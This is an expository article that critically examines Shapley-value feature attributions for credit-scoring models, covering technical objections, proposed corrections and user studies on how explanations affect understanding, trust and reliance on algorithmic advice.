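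Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, favor conditional values instead and develop ways to estimate them. They are concerned about charts that depend on inputs the model was never meant to receive. Olsen and Christensen, who also use the conditional version, warn that treating features as independent may break important dependencies in the data.

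Sundararajan and Najmi object to crediting unused features, and their single-reference version avoids doing so, but it still uses impossible combinations. When the reference is an applicant with neither entry, the recent and past-year bars are 30 and 10 points for the first network and 12.5 and 27.5 for the second, so their ranking still depends on the impossible case.

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues object to both averages and doubt that Shapley values are a suitable measure of importance at all. Bilodeau and colleagues report that their counterexamples can be solved by hand, yet produce attributions that conflict with human intuition.

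The marginal and conditional versions measure different things. The marginal one suits an officer who wants to know how the program responds to its fields, but its calculation includes cases that the officer has no reason to care about. Here the lender can avoid choosing between them by combining the two fields into one feature, "missed payments". Its bar is 35 points for both of the first two networks under either average, and none of the calculations uses the impossible case.

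Combining fields works when they clearly record the same thing, but it helps less when many features are loosely related, such as income, age and length of employment. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, both averages also give weight to suppressor variables, such as the card purchases in the earlier example.

### Can an irrelevant feature have the longest bar?

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva make a stronger criticism, first published in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They argue that exact Shapley values can rank features that are irrelevant to a prediction above relevant ones. The claim depends on a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the applicant's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that would no longer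 be sufficient if any feature were removed. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example with four yes-or-no features. The model outputs 1 if feature 1 is absent and exactly one of the other three is present, and 0 otherwise. For a case with none of the features, the output is 0. Fixing features 2, 3 and 4 as absent guarantees that output, so feature 1 is irrelevant. But with all 16 combinations equally likely, feature 1 has the largest Shapley value in magnitude, at +0.172, compared with −0.120 for each of the other three.

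The Shapley values are correct. Only 3 of the 16 combinations give an output of 1, and all of them require feature 1 to be absent. Learning that it is absent raises the average output from 3/16 to 3/8, which is why its bar is positive. Adding feature 1 alone would change nothing, while adding any one of the other features would change the output to 1. Feature 1 is therefore irrelevant to guaranteeing this prediction, but it matters to the model in nearby cases. If one of the other features were already present, adding feature 1 would change the output back to 0.

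Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. This happened in 105,184 of the 1,048,544 combinations of function and input, or about 10%. An irrelevant feature ranked first in only 0.2% of combinations. Most of these functions look nothing like a trained credit model, so the percentages don't show how often a lender would face the problem.

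A relevant feature can also get a Shapley value of zero. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with two yes-or-no features that outputs 1 whenever feature 1 is present. If feature 1 is absent, the output is 1.5 with feature 2 and −0.5 without it. For a case with both features, feature 1 alone guarantees the output of 1. Revealing it first raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, and revealing it second lowers the average from 1.25 to 1. The two effects cancel, so feature 1 gets 0 and feature 2 gets 0.25, even though removing feature 1 would change the output by 0.5. The paper also constructs continuous models with the same fault, so the fault is not limited to models with sudden jumps.

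### Corrections and replies

In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang called the whole concept of Shapley values for explainability fundamentally flawed. *The Explanation Game* (2025) blames the value function rather than the Shapley formula. It corrects the value function by setting v(S) to 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise, then applies the usual formula. In the two-feature example, feature 1 now gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0. Létoffé and colleagues report a proof that under this rule a feature gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

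For the lender's refusals, the corrected scores are 1/3 for each feature under the network, and 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 under the scorecard. The ordinary Shapley formula gave the same scores earlier for the refusal decision, with absent features as the reference. They agree because every feature raises the risk in both models, so a set of features that leads to refusal when the others are absent also guarantees refusal when they are present. For models like these, a lender can get the corrected scores by applying the ordinary formula to the decision instead of the probability.

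The definition of relevance also has a weakness, because it covers every combination of inputs, including impossible ones. With the lender's limit of 26.9%, the first two networks in the table of missed payments give different results. If the network returns 40% for the impossible case, a recent missed payment is enough to guarantee refusal, so the past-year field is irrelevant. If it returns 5%, guaranteeing refusal takes both fields, so the past-year field is relevant. The field's relevance therefore depends on the same meaningless prediction that affected the marginal average.

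Létoffé and colleagues describe a version that requires the guarantee to hold only for a sample of cases, such as the training data. Using real applicants would remove the problem in this example, and it makes sufficiency quick to check. However, a set that is sufficient in the sample may not be sufficient for a new applicant. For outputs on a continuous scale, the user also has to choose how large a change counts as a different prediction.

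Létoffé and colleagues' program, nuSHAP, estimates the corrected scores by sampling. They compared its rankings with SHAP's on 11 data sets, using a measure of overlap that is 1 for identical rankings. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 on a small data set about iris flowers to about zero on images of handwritten digits. The two programs estimate different scores, so their rankings would differ even if both made no errors, yet Létoffé and colleagues treat the low overlap as evidence against SHAP.

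Other researchers have accepted the criticism and proposed different remedies. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper on databases, suggests other measures derived from the Shapley value. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) cites work that replaces the Shapley value with power indices from voting theory, which measure how often a voter can decide an outcome.

Létoffé and colleagues also quote a defence of SHAP that appeals to its demonstrated effectiveness, its use in leading scientific journals and the more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper. They answer that popularity doesn't establish rigour, and that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP. This addresses the citations but not fully the claim of effectiveness. If researchers used SHAP to choose a hypothesis and then confirmed it by experiment, the discovery doesn't depend on how well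 the bars measure relevance. A study is much weaker if its only evidence is a ranking of bars.

### The case for dividing credit

A better defence of Shapley values is that how to divide credit is a legitimate question in itself. The lender's network puts the applicant 68.4 points above the reference, and someone may reasonably ask how much of that gap to assign to each feature. The effects of correcting one feature at a time can't be used as the shares, because each of the three effects is 46.2 points and together they add up to about twice the gap.

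Attributions that add up to the prediction are also on a familiar scale. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* explains predictions of complications by summing the attributions within each signal. It uses sums rather than averages because sums preserve the total and keep the signals' attributions on roughly the same scale as the model's output.

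Dividing credit can also reveal influences that an audit would miss by correcting one field at a time. Suppose a model adds 20 points of risk if an applicant's passport, place of birth, or both are foreign. When both are foreign, changing either field alone has no effect, so an auditor who tests them separately would find nothing. With a domestic applicant as the reference, each field has a Shapley bar of 10 points, which shows the auditor that both contribute to the score.

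With marginal and single-reference values, a field that the model doesn't use has an exact bar of zero for every applicant. A non-zero bar therefore proves that the model uses the field, at least for some combination of inputs. When debugging, a developer who sees a long bar for a branch number knows that the model has learned something it probably shouldn't have, and can run the model with different branch numbers to see what. Conditional values can't prove that the model uses a field, because they can also credit unused fields.

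A bar of zero doesn't show that the model ignores a feature, because effects can cancel for one applicant. In Létoffé and colleagues' two-feature model, feature 1 has a bar of zero whenever feature 2 is present, and a bar of 0.5 or −0.5 otherwise. An auditor who checked only cases with feature 2 would wrongly conclude that the model ignored feature 1. Auditors also have to allow for deliberate manipulation. Sarpong and Commey note that people can make attributions look harmless while barely changing the predictions.

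## What people learn from a points table and from a Shapley chart

An exact Shapley chart doesn't show what the model would predict if one input were different. John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, tested whether readers notice this and compared the chart with a points table. The participants, 400 adults from a French consumer panel, imagined that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan.

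They all considered the same application to borrow €1,500 over 26 months, with repayments taking 4% of disposable income. The applicant had been in work for five years and owned a car, and the bank had approved one earlier loan. John-Mathews trained two models on 1,000 German credit records: a logistic regression with whole-number weights, and a neural network with two layers of ten units. The models separated good from bad risks about equally well, and both rejected this application.

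Each group of 100 people saw something different:

- The first group saw no explanation.
- The second saw the regression's points table, which listed the points for every range of every feature. The applicant had 201 points and needed more than 210.
- The third saw a Shapley chart for the network, with green bars for features that had helped the application and red bars for features that had hurt it.
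- The fourth saw two counterfactuals for the network, which are statements of what would have reversed the decision. The network would have accepted a loan of between €3,000 and €4,000, or one lasting less than 12 months.

### Feeling able and being able

Participants first rated their agreement with statements such as "You understand the loan algorithm" from 1 to 7. Then they took a test with two questions on each of three subjects: the direction of a feature's effect, how to change the application, and what the algorithm would do in other cases. The table gives the average ratings and the average number of correct answers.

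| | No explanation | Points table | Shapley chart | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they understood the algorithm (of 7) | 4.06 | 4.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| Knew which way a feature had worked (of 2) | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Felt able to change the application (of 7) | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
| Knew what to change (of 2) | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Felt able to predict other cases (of 7) | 3.93 | 5.02 | 4.31 | 4.36 |
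| Predicted other cases (of 2) | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

The Shapley group felt more able than the group with no explanation to change the application and to predict other cases, but did hardly any better when tested on either. The points table raised both how able people felt and their test scores. These are group averages, so they don't show whether the people who felt most able were the ones who answered wrongly.

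Readers of the Shapley chart scored highest on whether a feature had helped or hurt the applicant, even though they rated their own understanding lower than the points-table group rated theirs. The chart's colours showed the direction of each feature's effect. A points table has no negative numbers, so its readers had to choose something to compare each feature's points with. They could take the 36 points for a 4% repayment rate as counting in the applicant's favour, although a 3% rate would have earned 39.

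John-Mathews tested each explanation only against no explanation, so the difference between 1.52 and 1.36 has no published test. It is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96, by a rough calculation that treats each participant's two answers as independent. The points table's lead on what to change is nearly nine standard errors by the same calculation, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

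### What the points table added

Estimation error can't explain why the Shapley group did poorly at identifying what to change. Exact values are easy to compute for six features, and more accurate bars would not have helped, because a bar for a €1,500 loan doesn't show how the network would treat a €3,500 loan. John-Mathews also chose an application for which both models had the same attribution, so both groups were reading about the same influences.

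The points table listed points for 28 feature values or ranges, while the chart had six bars. Four of the six test questions were about a change to the application, and anyone with the table could look up the answers, which the chart did not show.

| Change | Points before | Points after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrow €3,500 instead of €1,500 | 43 | 52 | +9 |
| Repay over 8 months instead of 26 | 9 | 19 | +10 |
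| Own life insurance instead of a car | 38 | 37 | −1 |
| Have more than two past approvals instead of one | 33 | 37 | +4 |

A scorecard's explanation would lose this advantage if the bank showed it as a chart. Compared with the best possible profile, the applicant lost 28 points on the length of the loan, 10 on property, 9 on the amount, 4 on past approvals, 3 on the repayment rate and none on employment. These numbers are exact, but "9 points lost on the amount" doesn't show whether to ask for more or less. Many applicants would ask for less, and they would lose another 4 points if the loan fell below €1,000. Even an applicant who knew that a shorter loan could help might lose points, because shortening it from 26 months to 20 loses 2 points, although shortening it to 8 months gains 10.

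The bank could also give readers of the network's chart most of the information in the points table. It could run the network once for each of the other 22 values or ranges, leaving the rest of the application unchanged, and print the results. The list would show how any single change would affect this applicant's result.

The scorecard's main advantage is that its points still add up when several features change together. Borrowing €3,500 over 8 months would bring the total to 201 + 9 + 10 = 220, whereas the network would have to be run again. None of the test questions involved two changes. John-Mathews concludes that practitioners should prefer simple or additive models where possible, but the experiment better supports showing people the alternatives than choosing one type of model.

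### Questions with surprising answers

The group with no explanation averaged 0.49 correct answers out of 2 on what to change. Guessing at random between the two definite answers to each question, without ever choosing "I don't know", would average 1. The score was probably low partly because the correct answer on the loan amount was to borrow more than twice as much, which most people would expect to make a refusal more likely.

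The counterfactual group's explanation contained both correct answers, yet the group averaged only 1.05. Some participants may have read carelessly, and others may not have believed that a larger loan could be easier to get. The Shapley group's low score could therefore reflect the expectation that larger loans are harder to get, as well as the missing information. Comparing the Shapley group with the no-explanation group is still fair because both answered the same questions.

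Counterfactuals also lowered the score for predicting other cases, from 0.78 to 0.56. John-Mathews suggests that they drew attention to the loan's amount and length and away from everything else. With only two questions, one odd item can have a large effect. The correct answer to the life insurance question depended on a single point out of 201 and contradicted the common assumption that an insurance policy is a better asset than a car.

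The models are also slightly inconsistent about a loan of €3,500. The network would accept it, but the scorecard would refuse it because the applicant would have exactly 210 points and the table requires more than 210. The test asked only how to increase the chances of approval, so the intended answer is still correct.

All 400 participants acted as applicants and judged one refusal. A loan officer who reads such charts every day might learn what they leave out. John-Mathews planned to repeat the experiment with another 400 people and a discriminatory refusal.

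### A study that found no advantage

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) found no overall advantage for interpretable models. The 168 participants who worked in education used models that predicted whether a student would fail, and the 168 who worked in real estate used models that predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000.

Each participant saw one interpretable model, either a linear regression or a decision tree, and one random forest, which combines many decision trees. Only some participants saw a SHAP chart with the forest. For each model, participants predicted the output for one case and named the model's most important feature overall. Their performance on both tasks did not differ significantly between the interpretable models and the forests, and they found the interpretable models more confusing.

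Results varied within each type. Participants did well at naming the most important feature with the regression or with the forest and its SHAP chart, and did worst with the decision tree. Many chose the feature at the top of the tree, whether or not it mattered most. The tree therefore lowered the average for interpretable models, but a scorecard is more like the regression.

The tasks also differed from John-Mathews's in ways that favoured the forest. Bell and colleagues showed everyone a ranking of the features' overall importance, so even people without a SHAP chart had the information to name the top feature. They presented the regression as a formula with a cut-off, and predicting its output took arithmetic that a points table would have simplified. In neither task did they ask what would happen if one feature changed, the question on which the points table had its largest lead.

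Participants answered only one question per task for each model, and some misunderstood the second task, naming the feature that mattered most for the case they were shown. Even so, the study is good evidence that people don't automatically understand a model that researchers classify as interpretable. They may need it presented in a form that suits their question.

### How far an explanation moves a prediction

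Another way to compare explanations is to measure how much people change their minds after seeing them. Burkart, Robert and Huber (2020), in *Are you sure?*, asked 80 people to predict Portuguese students' final grades, on a scale from 0 to 20. Each person made a prediction, received advice from a model and could then revise it, for five students in turn. The weight placed on the advice is

(second prediction − first prediction) / (advice − first prediction)

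so someone who moves from 10 to 12 after advice of 14 has given it a weight of 0.5.

One group received advice from a linear regression, with the characteristics that raised or lowered grades marked in green and red. The other three groups received advice from a random forest. The first of these saw no explanation, and the second saw a LIME explanation of each prediction. LIME fits a simple model to the forest's outputs near one case. The third group saw LIME explanations for three representative students. Burkart and colleagues also told participants the model's average error.

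| Adviser | Stated average error | Weight on advice | Participants' error before | Participants' error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 4.64 | 0.59 | 6.48 | 5.12 |
| Forest, no explanation | 2.90 | 0.42 | 6.32 | 4.51 |
| Forest, each prediction explained | 2.90 | 0.56 | 6.01 | 3.70 |
| Forest, three examples explained | 2.90 | 0.55 | 6.12 | 3.93 |

Participants gave the regression about as much weight as the explained forest, although the regression's average error was 60% larger. Each group saw only one adviser, so it had nothing to compare that error with. The four groups also rated their explanations almost equally useful, between 5.35 and 5.55 out of 7.

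Participants gave the unexplained forest the least weight, and Burkart and colleagues report that its difference from each of the other three was statistically significant. That significance is doubtful, because effects of the reported size would normally fall well short of it in groups of only 20 people. The tests appear to have counted each person's five predictions as separate observations, which overstates the certainty.

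The weights also measure how much participants were influenced, not how well they understood the model. Burkart and colleagues didn't ask participants what the model would do with a different student, so a person could score highly by trusting a chart they had misread. Because the forest's explanations came from LIME, the results may not carry over to Shapley charts.

### Legal experts and SHAP charts

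Specialists might read the charts more critically. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed several kinds of explanation to experts on the European Union's data protection law. That law gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions. Nine experts completed a questionnaire about two loan refusals by a random forest, one correct and one mistaken, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews.

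All nine saw a global SHAP chart, which averages the contributions over many applicants, and most found it of little use for understanding a particular refusal. They wanted the applicant's own details, and one asked for the percentage at which the bank counts someone as high-risk. John-Mathews's points table included such a threshold, a pass mark of 210.

Eight experts also saw local SHAP charts, which explain one applicant's prediction. Their comments ranged from "somewhat useful" to "too difficult for me", and several said that plain text would be clearer. They disagreed on whether the chart would help a customer contest the refusal, but most thought it was not enough to check whether the decision was lawful and fair.

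One expert suspected that the global chart was misleading because it seemed to imply that moving money from savings to a current account would improve the chance of a loan. John-Mathews's participants felt able to make this kind of inference. The expert was right to be suspicious, but State and colleagues collected opinions and didn't test whether the experts could predict the model's behaviour. State and colleagues also didn't show the experts a points table, so we can't tell from the complaints whether they would have preferred one.

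### Ratings and tests in recent studies

Many researchers still measure understanding by asking people whether they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated their understanding of explanatory charts at 3.96 out of 5 when a language model had explained the chart in words, and at 3.61 when it hadn't. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) scores each feature's understandability by averaging users' ratings. Such ratings can reveal that a chart is off-putting or a feature's name obscure, but they can also rise while test scores barely move, as they did in John-Mathews's Shapley group.

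Technical measures of fidelity can't replace asking people. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) found that standard faithfulness scores did not predict which Shapley charts fraud analysts and other participants would find clear.

User studies have often produced inconsistent findings on understanding and task performance, according to a survey cited in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025). Differences between the tests probably explain some of this inconsistency, as they do for the results of John-Mathews and of Bell and colleagues.

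*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps to tell people which feature values would change the prediction when the model is opaque. Its 236 participants estimated house prices with advice from a random forest that used ten features. The first group saw no explanation, and the second saw SHAP scores. The third saw a single set of feature values that would have lowered the predicted price by a fixed amount, and the fourth saw ranges of such values.

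Only the group shown ranges estimated prices significantly better than the group shown no explanation. This fits the idea that people benefit from seeing alternatives, but the evidence is weak because the differences between the three kinds of explanation were not significant. Participants could also see the forest's estimate, so the group shown ranges may have done better just by staying closer to it.

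The next task was a stricter test of understanding. Participants, who had already studied 20 of the forest's predictions, tried to guess its predictions for 20 more houses. After each guess they saw the forest's prediction, along with the explanation if their group had one. None of the groups with explanations guessed significantly better than the group without. Practice with many cases, which John-Mathews's participants never had, was therefore not enough to make the explanations useful for this purpose. Röber and colleagues did not include a scorecard, so we can't tell from their experiment whether practice with a points table would have worked better.

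## Whether explanations help people rely on the adviser when it is right

People who cannot predict a model's output may still use its advice well if they follow it when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means overriding correct advice.

Suppose an adviser recommends accepting or refusing each of 100 loan applications, and 80 of its recommendations are right. Because there are only two options, an officer who overrides a wrong recommendation makes the right decision. The table compares two officers who see the same 100 recommendations.

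| | First officer | Second officer |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 80) | 76 | 72 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | 15 | 8 |
| All recommendations followed | 91 | 80 |
| Correct decisions | 76 + 5 = 81 | 72 + 12 = 84 |

The second officer trusts the adviser less than the first does, but that trust is better calibrated. The second officer overrides four more correct recommendations and seven more wrong ones, and so makes three more correct decisions overall. An officer who followed every recommendation would score 80.

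The number of recommendations an officer follows is not enough to show whether the officer relies on the adviser when it is right. An officer who followed 80 of them at random would follow about 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones, and would make only 68 correct decisions. So an experiment that shows only that an explanation makes people follow advice more often does not show whether the explanation helped them. The weight of advice that Burkart and colleagues measured has this limitation, as do questionnaires about trust.

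### Calibrated probabilities and calibrated trust

Calibration can also refer to the model's own probabilities. A model is calibrated if, among applicants to whom it gives a 70% probability of default, about 70% do default. This depends on the model and the borrowers, not on what the officer does with the prediction.

Suppose the adviser reports 90% confidence in 60 of its recommendations and 65% in the other 40. It is right about 54 times in the first group and 26 in the second, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. An officer who follows every recommendation still makes about 20 mistakes. Another officer could have well-calibrated trust in a badly calibrated model if they had learned from experience that it is right about 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence.

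Calibrated confidence helps an officer decide which recommendations to check, because 14 of the 20 mistakes are among the 40 less certain recommendations. But the adviser is usually right about those 40 too, so low confidence alone is no reason to override it. To improve on the adviser's recommendations, the officer has to have information that the model lacks or notice a flaw in how the model used its inputs. An explanation could help the officer notice such a flaw.

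### More information and worse judgement

Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, tested this on 8,860 UK adults for the Financial Conduct Authority. They trained a decision tree on credit files to predict whether a borrower would miss a payment in the next 12 months. Participants imagined themselves as each of five credit applicants in turn and either accepted or challenged the algorithm's decision, earning money for correct answers. One acceptance and one refusal were right. The other three decisions were wrong refusals, each with a different cause:

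- Wrong data: the algorithm counted a debt collection account that the applicant did not have.
- Reliance on one feature: the algorithm looked only at debt collection accounts and ignored an income of £180,000 and low use of credit.
- A missing feature: the algorithm ignored relevant information, including an income of £280,000.

The control group's explanation listed all the data available to the algorithm, with averages for past applicants, but did not describe how the algorithm used the data. A second group saw only the features the algorithm had considered, with their importance and direction. A third group saw those features with past averages and the source of each piece of data. The fourth group saw the same as the third, plus the exact decision rule.

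The table gives the share of correct judgements in the control group and, for the other groups, the difference from that share in percentage points. The last row gives the share of people who felt confident they could challenge a wrong decision.

| | Data only | Features used | Features and data | Features, data and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Right acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
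| Right refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal: wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Refusal: one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Refusal: missing feature | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Confident of challenging errors | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

Nearly everyone accepted the right decisions whatever they saw, so the explanations had no effect on underreliance. They did increase overreliance on the two refusals that came from faulty logic. In the group that saw the rule, 41% accepted the refusal based on one feature, compared with 23% of the control group.

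Between 83% and 85% of the people who saw how the algorithm worked could name its most important feature, compared with 67% of the control group. Those who saw how it worked were also more confident, but they were worse at judging its decisions.

The last two columns give the cleanest comparison, because those groups' explanations differed only in whether they included the rule. Adding it reduced challenges to the refusal based on one feature from 71% to 59% of readers, and challenges to the refusal with the missing feature from 36% to 31%. The rule described the model exactly, so low fidelity can't explain the result. Belton and colleagues suggest that readers checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule rather than whether the rule was sound, though they note that the experiment was not designed to test this.

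The control group's explanation showed the ignored income next to the average for past applicants, while the other groups' explanations left out features that the algorithm had not considered. Some of the control group's lead may therefore come from having more information about the applicant rather than less about the algorithm.

The experiment also included a larger share of wrong decisions than most advisers would make. If 80% of decisions were right and the three kinds of error were equally common among the rest, the group that saw the rule would make about 2.5 fewer correct judgements per 100 than the control group, rather than 7 fewer. Belton and colleagues also labelled decisions right or wrong by their own predictions, so a participant who believed that a recent debt collection outweighed a high income would have been marked wrong for a defensible view.

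### A formula in plain sight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found a similar problem with a linear regression, which adds up its inputs as a scorecard does. The exact rule might therefore have misled people for reasons other than the unfamiliarity of decision trees. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the regression model's help. The model used two or eight features, and participants saw either its formula or only its prediction.

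Participants who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output best, which agrees with what John-Mathews found for the points table, but they followed the model no more closely than participants who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature version. On ordinary apartments, participants' final estimates were less accurate than the model's, so they would have done better to follow it, and seeing a simple formula did not reduce this underreliance.

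To test for overreliance, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the predicted price was far too high. Participants who could see the formula, which showed the cause of the error, corrected the price less than those who could not. This happened in both the first experiment, with 1,250 people, and the second, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high.

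The next two experiments suggest that the formula distracted people from the apartment. In the third, 1,000 participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw its formula corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, among participants who read a note pointing out the unusual apartments, the difference between those who saw the formula and those who did not almost disappeared. Similarly, a lender could ask officers to record their own view first or have software flag unusual applications.

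The evidence on overreliance comes mostly from that one invented apartment. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no significant difference in how far participants deviated from the prediction. The effect may therefore be limited to very odd cases.

### Shapley charts in risk reviews

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, whose 2026 audit was mentioned in the previous section, tested eight versions of the Shapley value in a setting closer to a loan officer's. Their 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five data sets covering fraud, credit, income and maternal health. The models were logistic regressions and boosted decision trees rather than neural networks.

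For each case, participants saw the model's score and how that score ranked against other cases' scores. Most reviews also included a chart of the four longest Shapley bars, with short written reasons. Participants could look up the case's data before they chose "risk" or "no risk". They then rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong and, if there was a chart, said whether it was clear or confusing. Each person saw several versions of the chart, in random order, as well as cases without a chart.

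The table uses odds ratios to compare five of the eight versions against no explanation. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The researchers adjusted the ratios for case difficulty and reviewer experience.

| Version of the Shapley value | Correct decision | Higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.55 |
| Single reference of average values | 1.05 | 1.49 |
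| Single reference of zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 |

The counterfactual version fills in unknown features with values from cases that would have received a different prediction. None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy, but the first three in the table clearly raised confidence. If reviewers without a chart reported strong confidence half the time, an odds ratio of 1.58 would mean that reviewers with one did so about 61% of the time.

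The accuracy results are less precise than one might expect from the number of reviews. For the conditional version, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.68 to 1.44, by a rough calculation from the published standard error. If reviewers were right 80% of the time without a chart, their accuracy with one could be between about 73% and 85%. Any benefit was therefore too small or inconsistent for the audit to detect, but the audit can't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

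Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe higher confidence without higher accuracy as a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. But they report accuracy, time, confidence and clarity, not how often reviewers followed wrong scores. Reviewers may have made the same decisions and felt surer of them. That would still matter in a lender's office, because an officer who feels sure is less likely to ask a colleague or request another document.

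Participants' confidence was also a poor indicator of whether the model was wrong. As the model's score moved further from the truth, the odds of a correct decision fell steeply (odds ratio 0.19), but the odds of higher confidence fell much less for the same increase in error (odds ratio 0.80). Many participants knew machine learning and Shapley values well, so inexperience with such charts is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

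### Stated confidence and feedback on outcomes

Other information on the screen may affect reliance more than the explanations do. In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) reanalysed two experiments, one on loan applications and one on job candidates, to compare the effects of an adviser's stated confidence and its explanations. The 242 participants saw the adviser's recommendation, its confidence and either a local explanation, which gave each feature's contribution to the case, or a model-centric one, which described rules or the model's general behaviour.

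When the adviser was right, participants' odds of making the right decision were 2.83 times as high if its stated confidence was high rather than low, and 1.46 times as high if they saw a local explanation rather than a model-centric one. The published coefficients imply that participants with a model-centric explanation were right about 49% of the time when the adviser's confidence was low and 73% when it was high. With local explanations, the figures were about 59% and 81%.

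The 2.83 probably overstates the effect of displaying confidence. The researchers picked different applications for the high- and low-confidence conditions, and applications that are easy for a model may also be easy for people. A fair test would show the same application with and without the confidence figure. The 1.46 doesn't have this problem, because Cau and Spano used data from experiments that assigned participants to explanations at random. However, it compares two kinds of explanation, so it doesn't show that either was better than none.

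Both ratios come only from cases where the adviser was right, so they show a reduction in underreliance. An explanation that persuaded everyone to agree, whether or not the adviser was right, would score very well on this measure. Cau and Spano had only 133 decisions on wrong recommendations made with low confidence. They report that local explanations reduced overreliance among people who don't much enjoy analytical thinking and increased it among people who do. About 33 decisions in each of the four groups is too little data to guide the design of an adviser.

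Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, compared explanations with outcome feedback, in which people learn what happened after each prediction they make. Participants estimated how likely couples were to want a second date after a speed-dating event, first alone and then with an AI adviser's prediction. One group saw a SHAP chart of the features that mattered most overall, another saw a LIME chart for the specific couple, and a third saw no chart. Half of each group also received outcome feedback.

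The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 800 and 711 people. Feedback raised the weight participants gave the advice by about 0.3 standard deviations each time. The charts raised it by 0.09 to 0.15 standard deviations, and only one of the four estimates was statistically significant. Feedback also made participants' final predictions more accurate in the first experiment, though not significantly in the second. The charts did not improve accuracy in either experiment.

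The published counts of individual predictions help explain why greater reliance did not improve accuracy. The table covers both experiments, without outcome feedback.

| Explanation | Prediction improved | Prediction got worse | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| SHAP, overall importance | 59% | 24% | 17% |
| LIME, this couple | 59% | 24% | 17% |

The charts led people to revise about 5% more of their predictions, but the extra revisions made predictions worse about as often as they improved them. The adviser was more accurate than the participants on average, so following it more often would usually help, but the charts didn't help people choose when to follow it.

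Feedback also has drawbacks. Ahn and colleagues found that after following the adviser made a prediction worse, participants gave less weight to the next piece of advice, and their next prediction also tended to be worse. One bad outcome is weak evidence that a predicted probability was wrong, since 30% of borrowers with a 70% risk of default will repay. A loan officer would also wait months for most outcomes, and would never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

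Expertise may matter too. Ahn and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which charts of feature importance and feature contributions slightly helped participants calibrate their trust, but only on a task they knew something about. They also cite a study in which data scientists and machine-learning practitioners tended to trust SHAP too much and misuse it. Knowing about lending may therefore help a loan officer more than understanding how SHAP works.

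### When the reasons show that a model is unfair

An explanation can also give people grounds to distrust the whole model. John-Mathews (2021), in *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability*, extended the loan experiment from the previous section to 800 people. Half considered a refusal by an algorithm that used the applicant's sex. This refusal was based on the record of a woman whom the algorithm would have accepted if she had been a man. The other half considered a refusal by an algorithm that did not use sex.

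| | Trust: sex not used | Trust: sex used | Critical comments: sex not used | Critical comments: sex used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points table | 3.7 | 3.7 | 35% | 51% |
| Shapley chart | 3.7 | 3.3 | 44% | 55% |
| Counterfactuals | 3.6 | 3.7 | 39% | 38% |

Trust fell after the sexist decision among people who saw the Shapley chart, but not among those who saw the points table. The table may have made the discrimination look minor, since it gave men 39 points and women 37, while the chart gave sex its own bar. Still, the share of people who criticised the decision rose by 16 percentage points among those who saw the table. The counterfactuals, which mentioned only the loan's amount and length, hardly changed trust or the share who criticised the decision.

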